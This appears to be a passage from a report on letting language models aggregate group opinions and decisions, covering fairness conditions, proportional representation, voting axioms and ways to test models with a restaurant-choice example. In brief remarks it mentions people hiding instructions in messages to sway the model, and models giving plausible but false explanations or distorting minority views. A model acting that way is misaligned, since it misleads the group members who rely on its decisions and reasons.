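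Moving a need from one member to another can also change how believable it is. If Ana mentioned eating satay with peanut sauce last week, a peanut allergy moved to her looks doubtful, and a model that discounts it for that reason isn't biased against her. The test should therefore use members whose other remarks are unrelated to the need.

The right choice after the need is gone depends on the rule. If Dev then rates Thai 5 and Italian 6, the lowest rating is 5 at both restaurants, so a model that follows the least-misery rule could reasonably pick either. It helps to add a version in which Dev says that both are fine, because the sum rule, the least-misery rule and majority voting then all choose Thai, and a model that still picks Italian is wrong under all three.

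The friends could also replace the allergy with loathing and see whether the answer changes. People disagree about how much loathing should count, so neither result would show bias, but the friends would learn which view the model's choices match and whether they agree with it.

### How much of the test the existing studies cover

None of these studies runs all four parts of the test. Yang and colleagues come closest to exchanging names by reversing job titles. Their test uses written requests and separates a person's label from what should count, but the prompt states whose request takes precedence, so the model doesn't have to weigh anyone's need. Hosseini and Khanna found that models' answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed the people, but their study used only numerical preferences.

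Zheng and colleagues come closest to the rewording test, but they altered the plan the model was judging and left the travellers' requests unchanged. A model that changes its score when a plan presents the same facts in a different order may well be sensitive to how Dev phrases his allergy, but this is an inference.

Du's method would be the easiest to extend. Its conflicting profiles already show which rule a model's choices resemble, and its identical repeats show how much change to expect by chance. Swapping the ratings of "you" and "the other user" would test anonymity with numerical ratings, and replacing the numbers with messages would allow the other parts to be tested.

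Yang and colleagues varied who had authority, and Zheng and colleagues varied how a plan described people's needs. The largest gap is that neither group compared decisions in which the same need belonged to different members or to nobody. Without that comparison, an Italian dinner for Dev fits six of the seven rows in the table.

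## Systems that turn many written opinions into one text, and the fairness conditions built for them

Some groups give a model a harder task than choosing a restaurant from a list. If a town asks 100 residents what to do with an empty plot of land, it receives 100 written statements and no list of options, so somebody has to write the options before anyone can choose.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why classical voting theory is poorly suited to turning many written opinions into one text. First, it assumes a fixed set of options, as in the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could not choose an intermediate arrangement even if it would have had more support. Second, it assumes that members have voted on every option, which nobody can do for a text that does not exist yet. A language model can write new texts and predict how each member would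 rate them. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader research agenda on using text processing in collective decisions, to be taken up by computational social choice, the field that studies voting methods as algorithms.

### When twenty people are owed a statement

Fish and colleagues first assume that a model answers certain questions perfectly and prove that a procedure built on its answers is fair. They then measure how close a real model comes to perfect answers.

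The procedure uses two kinds of question. The first is how a given member would rate a given statement. The second is which of all possible statements has the highest rth-best rating in a given set of members. If r is the size of the set, the answer is the statement that the least-misery rule would choose. If r is 1, it is a statement that suits one person perfectly.

The result is a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Fish and colleagues want the slate to satisfy a condition they call balanced justified representation. Suppose the town wants five statements from its 100 residents and matches each statement with 20 of them. The slate violates the condition if every such matching leaves a group of at least 20 residents who would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level and all rate their matched statements below that level.

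Suppose 60 residents want a playground, 20 want a garden and 20 want step-free paths. Each would rate a statement of their own wish 6 and any other statement 1. A slate with four statements about the playground and one about the garden violates the condition, because the 20 who want paths rate everything on it 1. A slate with three statements about the playground, one about the garden and one about the paths satisfies it. The condition ensures that a large enough group with a shared wish does not go entirely unrepresented. If only 19 residents wanted the paths, their group would be too small for this guarantee.

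The matching also prevents a large group from getting too few statements. Suppose 80 residents want a playground and 20 want a garden, and the slate has one statement about the playground and four about the garden. Everyone likes at least one statement, so the slate satisfies justified representation, an older condition designed for electing committees. It fails the balanced version because only 20 of the 80 can be matched with the playground statement, leaving the other 60 with garden statements.

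The procedure fills the slate one statement at a time.

1. It asks the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining residents is as high as possible.
2. It adds that statement to the slate and removes the 20 residents who rate it highest.
3. It repeats both steps until the slate has five statements.

To see why this works, suppose 20 residents would all give some statement X at least a 5, and Ana is among the first of them to be removed. All 20 are still present when that round begins, so X's 20th-highest rating is at least 5. The model picks a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, and Ana is among the 20 who rate it highest, so she gives it at least a 5. The original 20 residents therefore can't all end up with statements they rate below 5.

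The proof assumes that the model can take in all 100 residents at once. If it can read at most 16 at a time, Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee the condition. Suppose one statement would please everybody and, for every set of 16 residents, another would please only them. When the procedure asks about any 16 residents, the model may return the statement that pleases only those 16. Five such statements please at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they like, although the popular one would have pleased them all. Fish and colleagues consider such cases contrived. They prove that if the complexity of people's preferences is limited, the model only needs to read random samples of residents, and the samples needn't grow with the population.

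### What the condition counts

This condition uses each member's level of agreement rather than a ranking. Like the least-misery rule, it assumes that Ana's 5 means the same as Ben's 5, but it assumes nothing about the size of gains.

People who grade harshly can weaken their own group's claim. If 20 residents share a wish but one of them never rates a statement above 3, the group can complain only if all 20 rate the statements they are matched with below 3.

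The ratings also measure something narrower than welfare. In one survey, Fish and colleagues asked how well a statement captured the participant's viewpoint. A statement can capture a mild wish as fully as a serious need. Under the condition, 20 residents who can't enter the plot without step-free paths have the same claim as 20 who like flowers, and a group of only five wheelchair users has none. The condition gives groups influence in proportion to their numbers, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give it in proportion to their stakes.

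Fish and colleagues kept the idea that a process should treat all participants alike. They call this neutrality, though voting theorists usually call it anonymity, and they say it is clearly not enough to make a process democratic.

### Two pilots

The 2023 version of their paper reports a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A GPT-4 model turned the views of 100 US residents into five statements. Of 100 new participants, 75 said that one of these statements captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

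A later version reports an August 2024 survey about abortion that used GPT-4o and a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). Again, 100 people supplied the opinions and 100 others judged the results. Fish and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same opinions without their procedure. For each slate, they assigned 20 judges to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

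| Judges' rating of their matched statement | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The two pilots used different scales, so 93 out of 100 in the first and 84 in the second don't show that the system got worse. The comparison with the direct request is more informative, and the gap is small. A group that only wants most readers to feel well represented gets most of the benefit from the direct request.

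Only 16 judges rated their matched statement below 5, so no group of 20 can have a fairness complaint at level 5 or lower, whatever else the model could have written. A violation is possible only at level 6, and it would require 20 of the 46 judges who gave less than a 6 to agree that some statement captures their views exceptionally. Fish and colleagues could check only the statements on the competing slate, and the largest group that agreed on one of them had five members. For the slate from the direct request, the largest such group had nine.

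The five people in that group all gave a 6 to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. The slate had three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it, and one expressing unease about abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. Whether five people in 100 should have got a statement of their own depends on the size of the slate, which the organisers chose.

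The pilot also couldn't test a group decision, because it produced a slate of statements rather than a single choice. A report can include five conflicting statements, but a country needs one abortion law and the four friends need one restaurant. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes summarising opinions to support deliberation and aggregating them to support a decision. Democratic objections to delegation are stronger when the model decides.

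### Word limits and imperfect models

GPT-4o makes mistakes on both kinds of question. When Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's ratings, the model's prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time. It was also bad at finding groups of people who could agree, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the groups and used the model to write a statement for each one.

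*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the proof to models that make mistakes. If the model always finds a statement with at least half as many supporters as the best one, the guarantee holds only for groups twice as large. With 100 residents and five statements of equal length, a like-minded group then needs 40 members, rather than 20, to be sure of a statement. Errors in predicting ratings also weaken the guarantee gradually.

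Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, a tenth holds the opposite, and the slate may have 100 words. Two statements of ten words each would give everyone something to agree with, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The revised condition requires 90 words for the opinion of the nine, so the space an opinion gets reflects how common it is. They tested their system on drug reviews and on an online discussion about city improvements, and report that it beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

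A town could also check the result without trusting the model, which matters because someone might hide instructions to the model in their message. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's own statements as well as on the slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation. This check would miss a better statement that nobody wrote, but it scrutinises the system at least as much as an ordinary vote among members' proposals would.

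### The Habermas Machine

Other designers wanted one text that the whole group could accept. Tessler and colleagues presented the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. A language model trained for the purpose writes 16 candidate group statements.
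3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picks the winner of this simulated election.
4. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
5. The real members rank those four, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups that used the machine, including in a citizens' assembly, moved towards a common position and became less polarised. They also found that minority opinions, not just the majority's, noticeably influenced the winning statements.

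Chooi and colleagues object that this was an average over the groups in the experiments, and that nothing in the design protects a minority in any particular group. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, always elects a statement that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. If 51 of 100 residents slightly prefer one statement to all the others, it wins even if it insults the other 49 residents.

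Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because adding exact copies of a candidate doesn't change the result, which looks useful when a model may write the same thing many times. Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong property for finding common ground. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one insulting one. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the rule treats them as a single candidate, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it, no matter how rarely the model writes such statements.

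### A veto in proportion to size

Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, a condition that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A coalition with a share t of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than a share 1 − t of the available statements to it. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. For example, 30 percent of the residents can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the available statements to it. A small coalition can block only a statement that its members all consider worse than nearly everything else available. In the example with the insult, any group with more than 1 percent of the members can block it if they all prefer the 99 neutral statements.

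The Pareto condition is the special case in which the coalition is the whole group. Then t is 1, so the group can block a statement if everybody prefers a single alternative to it. Smaller coalitions can also block a statement, but the fewer members they have, the more alternatives they must all prefer to it.

Suppose the four friends have a list of ten restaurants. Each friend is a quarter of the group, so each can block any restaurant if they prefer more than 7.5 of the others to it. Everyone can therefore rule out their two least favourite places. Dev can use one of his vetoes on the Thai restaurant, but he gets only two, however dramatically he writes.

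Dev loses this protection if the list has only two restaurants. He prefers one of the two to Thai, which is half the list, but he would need to prefer more than three quarters of it to block Thai. Ana, Ben and Cleo together have to exceed only a quarter to block the Italian restaurant, so they can block it, and the friends eat Thai. The condition uses only rankings, so an allergy counts no more than a dislike. It protects someone with a rare need only if the list is long enough and most of it suits them.

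The effect of a veto therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list. If eight of the ten restaurants are Thai, Dev can strike out only two of them. When a language model writes the options, Chooi and colleagues measure the share of statements by how likely the model is to write them, so a model that favours one theme can shrink or enlarge a minority's veto. They say the group has to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable, and suggest a model tuned to be neutral or one that answers from the viewpoint of a randomly drawn member.

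Nobody can ask 100 people to rank every possible text, so Chooi and colleagues relax the condition by a small margin ε. To block a statement, a coalition must then prefer a share of more than 1 − t + ε of all possible statements to it. Chooi and colleagues prove that drawing random samples of statements and asking members which one in a sample they like least will very probably find a statement that meets the relaxed condition. The number of questions grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin requires about four times as many, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

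In the experiments, the Schulze rule sometimes picked statements that violated the condition by a wide margin. Compromise statements written by a language model did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. But ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the experiments show how the rules differ on artificial electorates, not whether real minorities would feel better treated.

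### Fairness while the text is being written

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) criticises earlier systems for applying fairness only after the model has written something, or for telling the model to be fair with no guarantee that it will comply. Either way, the model decides which parts of people's opinions to mention and which compromises to consider, and nobody can see how.

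Their system applies a fairness rule as it builds the text token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each member has a stand-in, such as a language model that has read their opinion, which gives a probability for every possible next token. A member's score for a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In their toy example, one member wants solar power and the other nuclear power. Both stand-ins give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. They then give the addition "with a diverse portfolio" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the scores for the full statement are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

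| Statement | Nuclear member | Solar member | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Go nuclear | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the group wants a single statement, the system follows the least-misery rule by searching for the statement whose lowest score from any member is highest, and it picks the diverse portfolio. Blair and Larson report that this search served the worst-off simulated member better than the Habermas Machine did.

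If the group accepts a lottery over statements, it can be guaranteed one in the ex-ante core, meaning that no coalition could do better with only its own share of the draw. A coalition with a share t of the members can object to a lottery if another lottery's expected scores, multiplied by t, are at least as good for all of them and better for at least one. Suppose the system always wrote "go nuclear", which the solar member scores at 0.20. She is half the group and scores the diverse portfolio at 0.56. Half of that is 0.28, which is more than 0.20, so she can object.

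A lottery that maximises the product of the members' expected scores always meets this condition. Dividing all of Dev's scores by ten doesn't change which lottery wins, so this method avoids the problem of members scoring on different scales, which made the sum rule switch restaurants. But the guarantee holds only before the draw, and the draw can still produce a statement that some member detests.

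The stand-ins are also a weak point. Dev's stand-in scores a sentence by how likely it would be to write that sentence, but Dev may fully agree with a sentence he would never have phrased that way. Each extra token can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so the method tends to favour short statements. A general language model still has some control over the agenda, because it proposes the tokens that the stand-ins score.

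### Whether the text represents minorities

All these guarantees concern members' preferences as the software estimates them. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested embeddings, a common way of comparing opinions that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of real opinions twice, once with the same position in different words and once with the opposite position in nearly the same words. An embedding that tracks preferences should place the rewrite with the same position closer to the original.

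The best of four standard embedding models was right on 48.3 percent of 875 such tests, slightly worse than guessing, and the other three were right on 26.7, 8.2 and 6.3 percent. The same models were right 58 to 65 percent of the time on participants' actual ratings and votes, apparently because people who agree often use similar words. Training on rewritten pairs like these improved the results considerably.

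This weakens the evidence that the Habermas Machine reflected minority opinions, because Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of those opinions with a text embedding model. If that model behaves like the four in the test, the winning statements may have used a minority's vocabulary without expressing its position.

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 3,000 participants wrote opinions on ten questions, and another 4,500 people judged summaries of those opinions. The judges assessed how well each summary represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of it as a basis for policy. The researchers trained a small model to imitate these judgments and used it to evaluate summaries by 18 language models. The summaries underrepresented minority positions, and scored higher on representativeness for majority views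 than for the opinions of people who identified themselves as a minority.

The small model agreed only moderately with human judges, so the finding needs direct confirmation. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation. If nine people want a playground and one wants a garden, a proportional summary gives 90 percent of its words to the playground, and the tenth person will probably feel less represented than the others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also warns that summaries can depend on the order of the contributions, which is harder to justify.

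### Whether losers accept the result

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied it in an experiment with 181 online workers. An AI interviewer talked to some participants for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work-related policies. Some participants also used an interactive display that placed interviewees on a scale of predicted support for each proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The display let participants read and hear the experiences behind the interviewees' views. The experiment varied the interview and the display separately to estimate the effect of each.

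All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display nevertheless found the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. The display did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and it sometimes drew attention to how divided they were.

The AI in this study interviewed people, predicted their positions and selected parts of their interviews, but it did not make the decisions. The final screen reported a majority vote. The results therefore support having a model pass on what each member said and letting the members vote, more than they support having the model weigh the messages itself. The result also did not affect anyone's wages, and people may find it easier to accept losing a vote about a hypothetical policy than a vote about what they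 will eat for dinner.

The stories may matter more than an explanation of the method, which made no difference to people's opinions in the studies by Barile and colleagues. A group of friends could easily copy the successful part of the experiment by having the model quote what Dev wrote about his allergy when it recommends the Italian restaurant.

But participants' approval is weak evidence that a decision was fair. The display made decisions seem more legitimate to people who had lost, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would do this only for fair decisions. A company that wanted its users to accept biased recommendations could use the same display.

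## Which conditions a group should insist on before letting a language model decide

People's approval of a decision is weak evidence that it was fair, and a group can't look inside a language model to see how it weighed their messages. But the members can agree on how a trustworthy model would behave and then use test cases to check whether the model behaves that way. Eight conditions are worth considering.

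1. Exchanging the members' names doesn't change the decision.
2. Changing the order of the messages or the labels of the options doesn't change it either.
3. The model follows an informed unanimous preference.
4. Every member can affect the decision.
5. Nobody does worse by taking part than by staying silent.
6. The group has a written list of what may count as a stake.
7. The group chooses the aggregation rule, or knowingly leaves the choice to the model.
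8. The model gives its reasons, and members can contest them.

No single list of conditions suits every group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the relevance of a voting axiom depends on the application. For example, false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts, matters in an online vote but not in a faculty meeting where professors raise their hands. A town that collects statements online should therefore insist on it, while four friends in a group chat can ignore it.

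### Names, order and labels

A member's name doesn't show how hungry or ill they are, so swapping "Ana" and "Dev" throughout the messages shouldn't change which restaurant the model chooses. Anyone who can send the model messages can check this. The check is one part of the four-part test for distinguishing bias from attention to members' needs.

A good decision can fail the condition if the model has information that the messages leave out. Suppose three of the four friends mildly prefer Thai today and Dev mildly prefers Italian, but the model has a record of Dev giving way at the last three dinners. It picks Italian because it is his turn. If Ana and Dev swap names in the messages, Ana is the one who wants Italian, but she has had her way all month, so the model picks Thai. The friends can avoid this problem by writing the history into the messages, where everybody can also check it.

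Conitzer and colleagues doubt that anonymity always suits AI systems, because some people who give feedback have more experience, and some merely repeat what others think. A hiring committee might want to give more weight to the member who has done the job. It can do this and still satisfy anonymity if her statement mentions her experience, since anyone with the same experience would get the same weight.

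In hiring, the names that matter most are those of the candidates, who are the options, not the members of the group. A model that ranks the same application lower under a different name fails the condition on labels.

The order of the messages usually shows only who typed fastest, but it can affect meaning, as when Ben writes "same as Ana" and later "actually, forget that". Testers should therefore keep each member's messages in sequence and shuffle the order of the members. They should also shuffle the options and replace the options' names with neutral letters.

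A model can pass all these tests and still make a decision that depends on how someone listed the options. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one. If the group lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them. Under plurality voting, each floor then gets 26 percent and the Indian restaurant wins. Groups that let a model write the options should also check whether listing one of them twice changes the result.

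### Unanimity and influence

The model has to follow the restated Pareto condition only if the members are informed, their reasons are compatible and the choice affects nobody else. The first requirement covers facts that some members know and others don't, but not facts available only to the model. If an inspector closed the Thai kitchen this morning, four friends who all want Thai may have pooled everything they know and still be wrong. A model that has seen the news should tell them and ask again, rather than book the Thai restaurant or switch to the Italian one without telling them.

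When a group is choosing between two restaurants, a tester only has to check whether the model ever goes against an informed unanimous preference. When the model writes the options itself, the tester has to look for an alternative that everybody would have preferred. Bachmann and colleagues suggest drawing alternatives at random and counting how often everyone prefers one of them to the model's answer. This works only if the tester knows the possible answers well enough to draw good ones, so they add that members could propose alternatives.

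In a consultation with 400 residents, almost any two options will divide the residents, so a model can meet the condition and still serve most people badly. Bachmann and colleagues also state a majority version, under which a system should not choose y if most people prefer an available x. That version would apply much more often, but it would forbid the Italian dinner, since three of the four friends prefer Thai.

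The condition that every member can affect the decision rules out models that ignore a member. Testing can show that a model meets this condition, but not that it fails. Suppose a group is choosing a restaurant. If changing Dev's message changes the model's choice even once, Dev can affect the decision. If a hundred different messages from Dev make no difference, some other message might still have changed the choice.

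The condition is also weak. A model that considers Dev's wishes only when the other three are undecided satisfies it, and he may wait years to have any influence. Bachmann and colleagues mention a stronger idea from research on fairness over time: x percent of the members should be able to influence at least x percent of the decisions. Dev is a quarter of the group, so he should be able to influence at least 13 of 52 weekly dinners. The friends can check this against their own records, without access to the model. But a strict quota would also reserve 13 dinners for Ben, who may not care where he eats, and Bachmann and colleagues say that a good mechanism would ideally account for how strongly people feel.

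### Taking part should never hurt

Some voting rules punish people for voting. Suppose six colleagues rank three restaurants.

- Ana and Ben: Thai, Italian, Mexican.
- Cleo and Dev: Italian, Mexican, Thai.
- Eva and Finn: Mexican, Thai, Italian.

Their rule drops the restaurant with the fewest first choices and counts again. If restaurants tie for fewest, it drops the one that comes first in the alphabet. All three tie, so Italian drops out, Cleo's and Dev's votes move to Mexican, and Mexican wins by 4 to 2. If Ana had stayed silent, Thai would have had only one first choice and dropped out. Ben's vote would have moved to Italian, which would have won by 3 to 2. By voting, Ana got her last choice instead of her second.

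Theorists call this the no-show paradox, and the participation condition forbids it. Bachmann and colleagues apply the condition to AI systems. They write f for the system, X for the request and Pᵢ for what member i states. Y ≿ᵢ Z means that member i likes outcome Y at least as much as outcome Z. Participation then requires, for every member i,

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≿ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ).

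The left side is the outcome when everyone takes part, and the right side is the outcome when member i stays silent. The paper's inequality has the two sides reversed. As printed, it would mean that nobody could gain by taking part, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

The condition rules out some respectable methods, including the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose its statements. This method always elects an option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Moulin proved in 1988 that any rule that does this must sometimes produce the no-show paradox when there are four or more options and enough voters.

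Written statements create a different difficulty because they contain facts as well as preferences. Suppose Ben writes, "I'd like Thai, though Dev won't tell you that peanuts put him in hospital last year." The model would have picked Thai without this message but now picks Italian, so Ben gets a worse result by taking part, even though neither he nor the model did anything wrong. Something similar happens when a member of a hiring committee supports a candidate but discloses that he is her cousin.

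A better test for written statements compares Ben's message with one that contains the same facts but no preference. If he gets a worse result when he adds his preference for Thai, stating it has counted against him. An outsider can run both versions, but only Ben can say with authority which of the two dinners he prefers.

### Measuring how often a model breaks a condition

A language model will probably break most of these conditions now and then. Bachmann and colleagues point out that even much simpler, well-established voting rules satisfy some basic axioms only most of the time, so they propose counting violations. To measure violations of participation, a tester collects many profiles, picks a member, and compares the decisions with and without that member's statement. If taking part leaves the member worse off in 6 of 300 comparisons, the measured violation rate is 2 percent.

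If the friends in every test profile agree, almost any model will pass. The tests should therefore resemble the group's real decisions and include many profiles where reasonable rules give different results.

If a tester finds no violations in 300 independent trials, the model may still break the condition, but the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it does so at most about 1 percent of the time. A model with a true violation rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 trials, which is below 5 percent if p is 1 percent or more. When every trial is clean, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate.

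For a group that decides something every day, a rate of 1 percent means three or four violations a year, and a 97 percent chance of at least one. The group would need about 1,100 trials without a violation to bring the bound down to one a year. To be equally confident that the chance of any violation in a year is at most 5 percent, it would need more than 21,000. Friends who eat out once a week would see a violation about every two years at a rate of 1 percent. They could easily accept this if the model picked a different restaurant after two names were swapped, but not if it sent Dev to a restaurant that cooks with peanuts.

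Trials are independent only if they differ enough. Three hundred rewordings of the same dinner decision mostly provide evidence about that one decision. Testing all four members of 75 profiles also gives fewer than 300 independent trials, because the four comparisons in each profile share the same request and messages. Using 300 profiles and testing one member from each is safer.

An average can also hide which members the violations affect. If a quarter of the tested members have a dietary need, only 75 of the 300 clean trials involve people like Dev. The upper bound on their violation rate is then about 4 percent, or up to about 15 violations a year for someone whose group decides daily.

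A model may also give different answers to identical messages, so a changed answer after a name swap isn't always a violation. The group can apply the strict standard only to clear cases, where every rule it would accept gives the same answer. For close calls, it should compare any change with repeated runs of the original messages, as in the four-part test.

When a company updates its model, old test results become less reliable. A group that depends on them needs to keep using the version it tested, or test again.

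### What counts as a stake, and which rule applies

If the group writes down what may count as a stake, Dev knows what to mention and the others can check that the model counted nothing else. They can do this by testing one feature at a time, as with the director's rank.

Any list of conditions will omit needs that nobody foresaw, so members should be able to propose additions before the model decides. A list that only members write may also omit the needs of people outside the group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up the answers is a fair way to measure how much users would enjoy the model, but not a fair way to decide whether to build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. For judgments about harmful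 content, they would consider giving priority to the people most affected, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm.

Members may disagree about how much each item should count. Averaging their proposals gives them a reason to exaggerate, and Conitzer and colleagues show how the median can help. Suppose one person rates something 3 out of 10 and expects the other two to rate it 6. Honest ratings would average 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't change the result. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for setting the numerical thresholds a system must meet, which could include its highest acceptable violation rate.

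Medians taken separately can be inconsistent with each other when the numbers are related. Suppose three members of a hiring committee each divide 10 points among teaching, research and administration. Each gives 6 points to a different skill and 2 to each of the others. The median for every skill is 2, so the medians add up to 6 instead of 10. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove results about manipulation, inconsistencies of this kind and how well groups track the truth. They conclude that the median method is imperfect but performs reasonably well.

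A group also has to choose an aggregation rule, even if it doesn't use a language model. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, such as restaurants.

| | 4 people | 4 people | 9 people | 4 people | 2 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Thai | Thai | Italian | Mexican | Mexican |
| Second | Italian | Mexican | Mexican | Thai | Italian |
| Third | Mexican | Italian | Thai | Italian | Thai |

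The winner depends on the voting method. Giving 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second elects Mexican, with 25 points to 24 for Italian and 20 for Thai. Eliminating the restaurant with the fewest first choices removes Mexican, and Thai then beats Italian by 12 votes to 11. A third method compares the restaurants in pairs. The three majorities form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest one, Thai over Italian, and elects Italian.

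The friends should therefore choose the rule before they know which option would win under each one. If they just want a restaurant and, reasonably, have no opinion about voting methods, they can leave the choice to the model. But Du found that the models' choices then still varied with the model and the kind of ratings, so friends who tell a model to use any reasonable method are in effect accepting whichever reasonable answer it gives.

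It is easy to test whether a model follows the group's rule when members submit ratings. If they write statements instead, the model first has to turn each message into ratings, and a mistake there can lead to the wrong choice even if the arithmetic is correct. If the model shows the ratings it inferred, each member can correct their own, and anyone can check the total.

### Reasons and a way to object

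Explanations help most when they let people correct a mistake. In the system that Fulay and colleagues built, participants saw where the model had placed them on the scale of support for a proposal, together with the excerpts from their interview that others would see. They could change their placement using a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" The friends could likewise correct a list of the wants and needs the model has inferred for each of them.

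A model's explanation of its decision can be plausible but false. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn that models are good at producing credible justifications for almost anything, and that asking one to trace its decision back to people's statements would be a precarious form of accountability. But a group can test an explanation by changing the statements and asking again. If the model says it chose Italian because of Dev's allergy, the friends can delete the allergy and ask again several times. If it still nearly always picks Italian, the allergy wasn't decisive.

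Requiring reasons can also do harm. Ana may have told the model privately that she can't afford the Italian restaurant, and a full explanation would reveal this to everyone. The explanation could mention only that one member has a financial reason, but in a group of four the others may guess who it is. Groups should agree beforehand whether private messages may count, because the other members can't contest a reason they aren't shown.

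A right to object also needs limits when answers vary by chance. If a model picks Italian 88 percent of the time and Thai otherwise, a member who can demand up to five reruns has a 47 percent chance of getting Thai at least once. An objection should therefore point to a missing fact, a misread message or a broken rule. The other members, or someone they trust, should judge whether it is valid.

### Where people draw the line

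Some people would let a model collect ballots but leave the decision to a fixed rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe a version in which a language model turns each person's written comments into something formal, such as a partial ranking, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The model could still misread someone, but that person could see the misread ranking and correct it.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) give the strongest reasons for this restriction in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (a revised version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*). They argue that democracy must above all let people with conflicting interests and values live together, so those who lose must have a reason to accept the result. The losers of a majority vote can see that they lost, and with a fixed mathematical rule, anyone can rerun the calculation. But a language model's decision may not be reproducible,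 nobody can inspect how the model reached it, and somebody may have influenced it with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali say that procedures for settling conflicts must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models can't currently meet this standard and arguably never will.

A group can save the messages, the model version and its random settings so that anyone can reproduce the decision. Rerunning it would show that nobody altered the answer, but not that the answer was right. Testing the model doesn't fully solve this either, because tests measure its behavior across many cases, while the loser wants to know why they lost this one.

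The argument from losers is weaker when the loser is Dev, because a three-to-one vote explains the outcome to him clearly but still sends him to a restaurant that could put him in hospital. Lazar and Manuali anticipate this kind of problem by endorsing majority voting with constitutional limits that protect basic rights and persistent minorities. A small group can set similar limits by ruling out unsafe restaurants before it votes.

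Lazar and Manuali do think models could help people find and understand public information, and could eventually summarise responses to consultations well. They report that when researchers used models to analyse public comments to a US government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models are also worse at picking out rare but important points, such as a minority's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. Dev's message would be one of these if it arrived among 400 others. Human summarisers make mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali would hold models to a higher standard, because nobody can hold a model accountable and one model can repeat the same bias in many more cases.

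Revel and Pénigaud would let models influence public decisions but not make binding ones. They compare a model's account of what a group wants to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. One reason they give is that everyone should be able to understand the rules by which others gain power over them, and see that everyone else understands them too. Counting votes meets this standard, but a model that turns sentences into weights doesn't. They add that we can't verify that a model treated all statements equally.

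Tests that swap names and statements partly answer the last point, since they can bound how often a model treats people unequally. They can't show that it treated everyone equally on a particular occasion. Revel and Pénigaud concede that majority rule has a similar gap, because an equal vote doesn't guarantee equal consideration.

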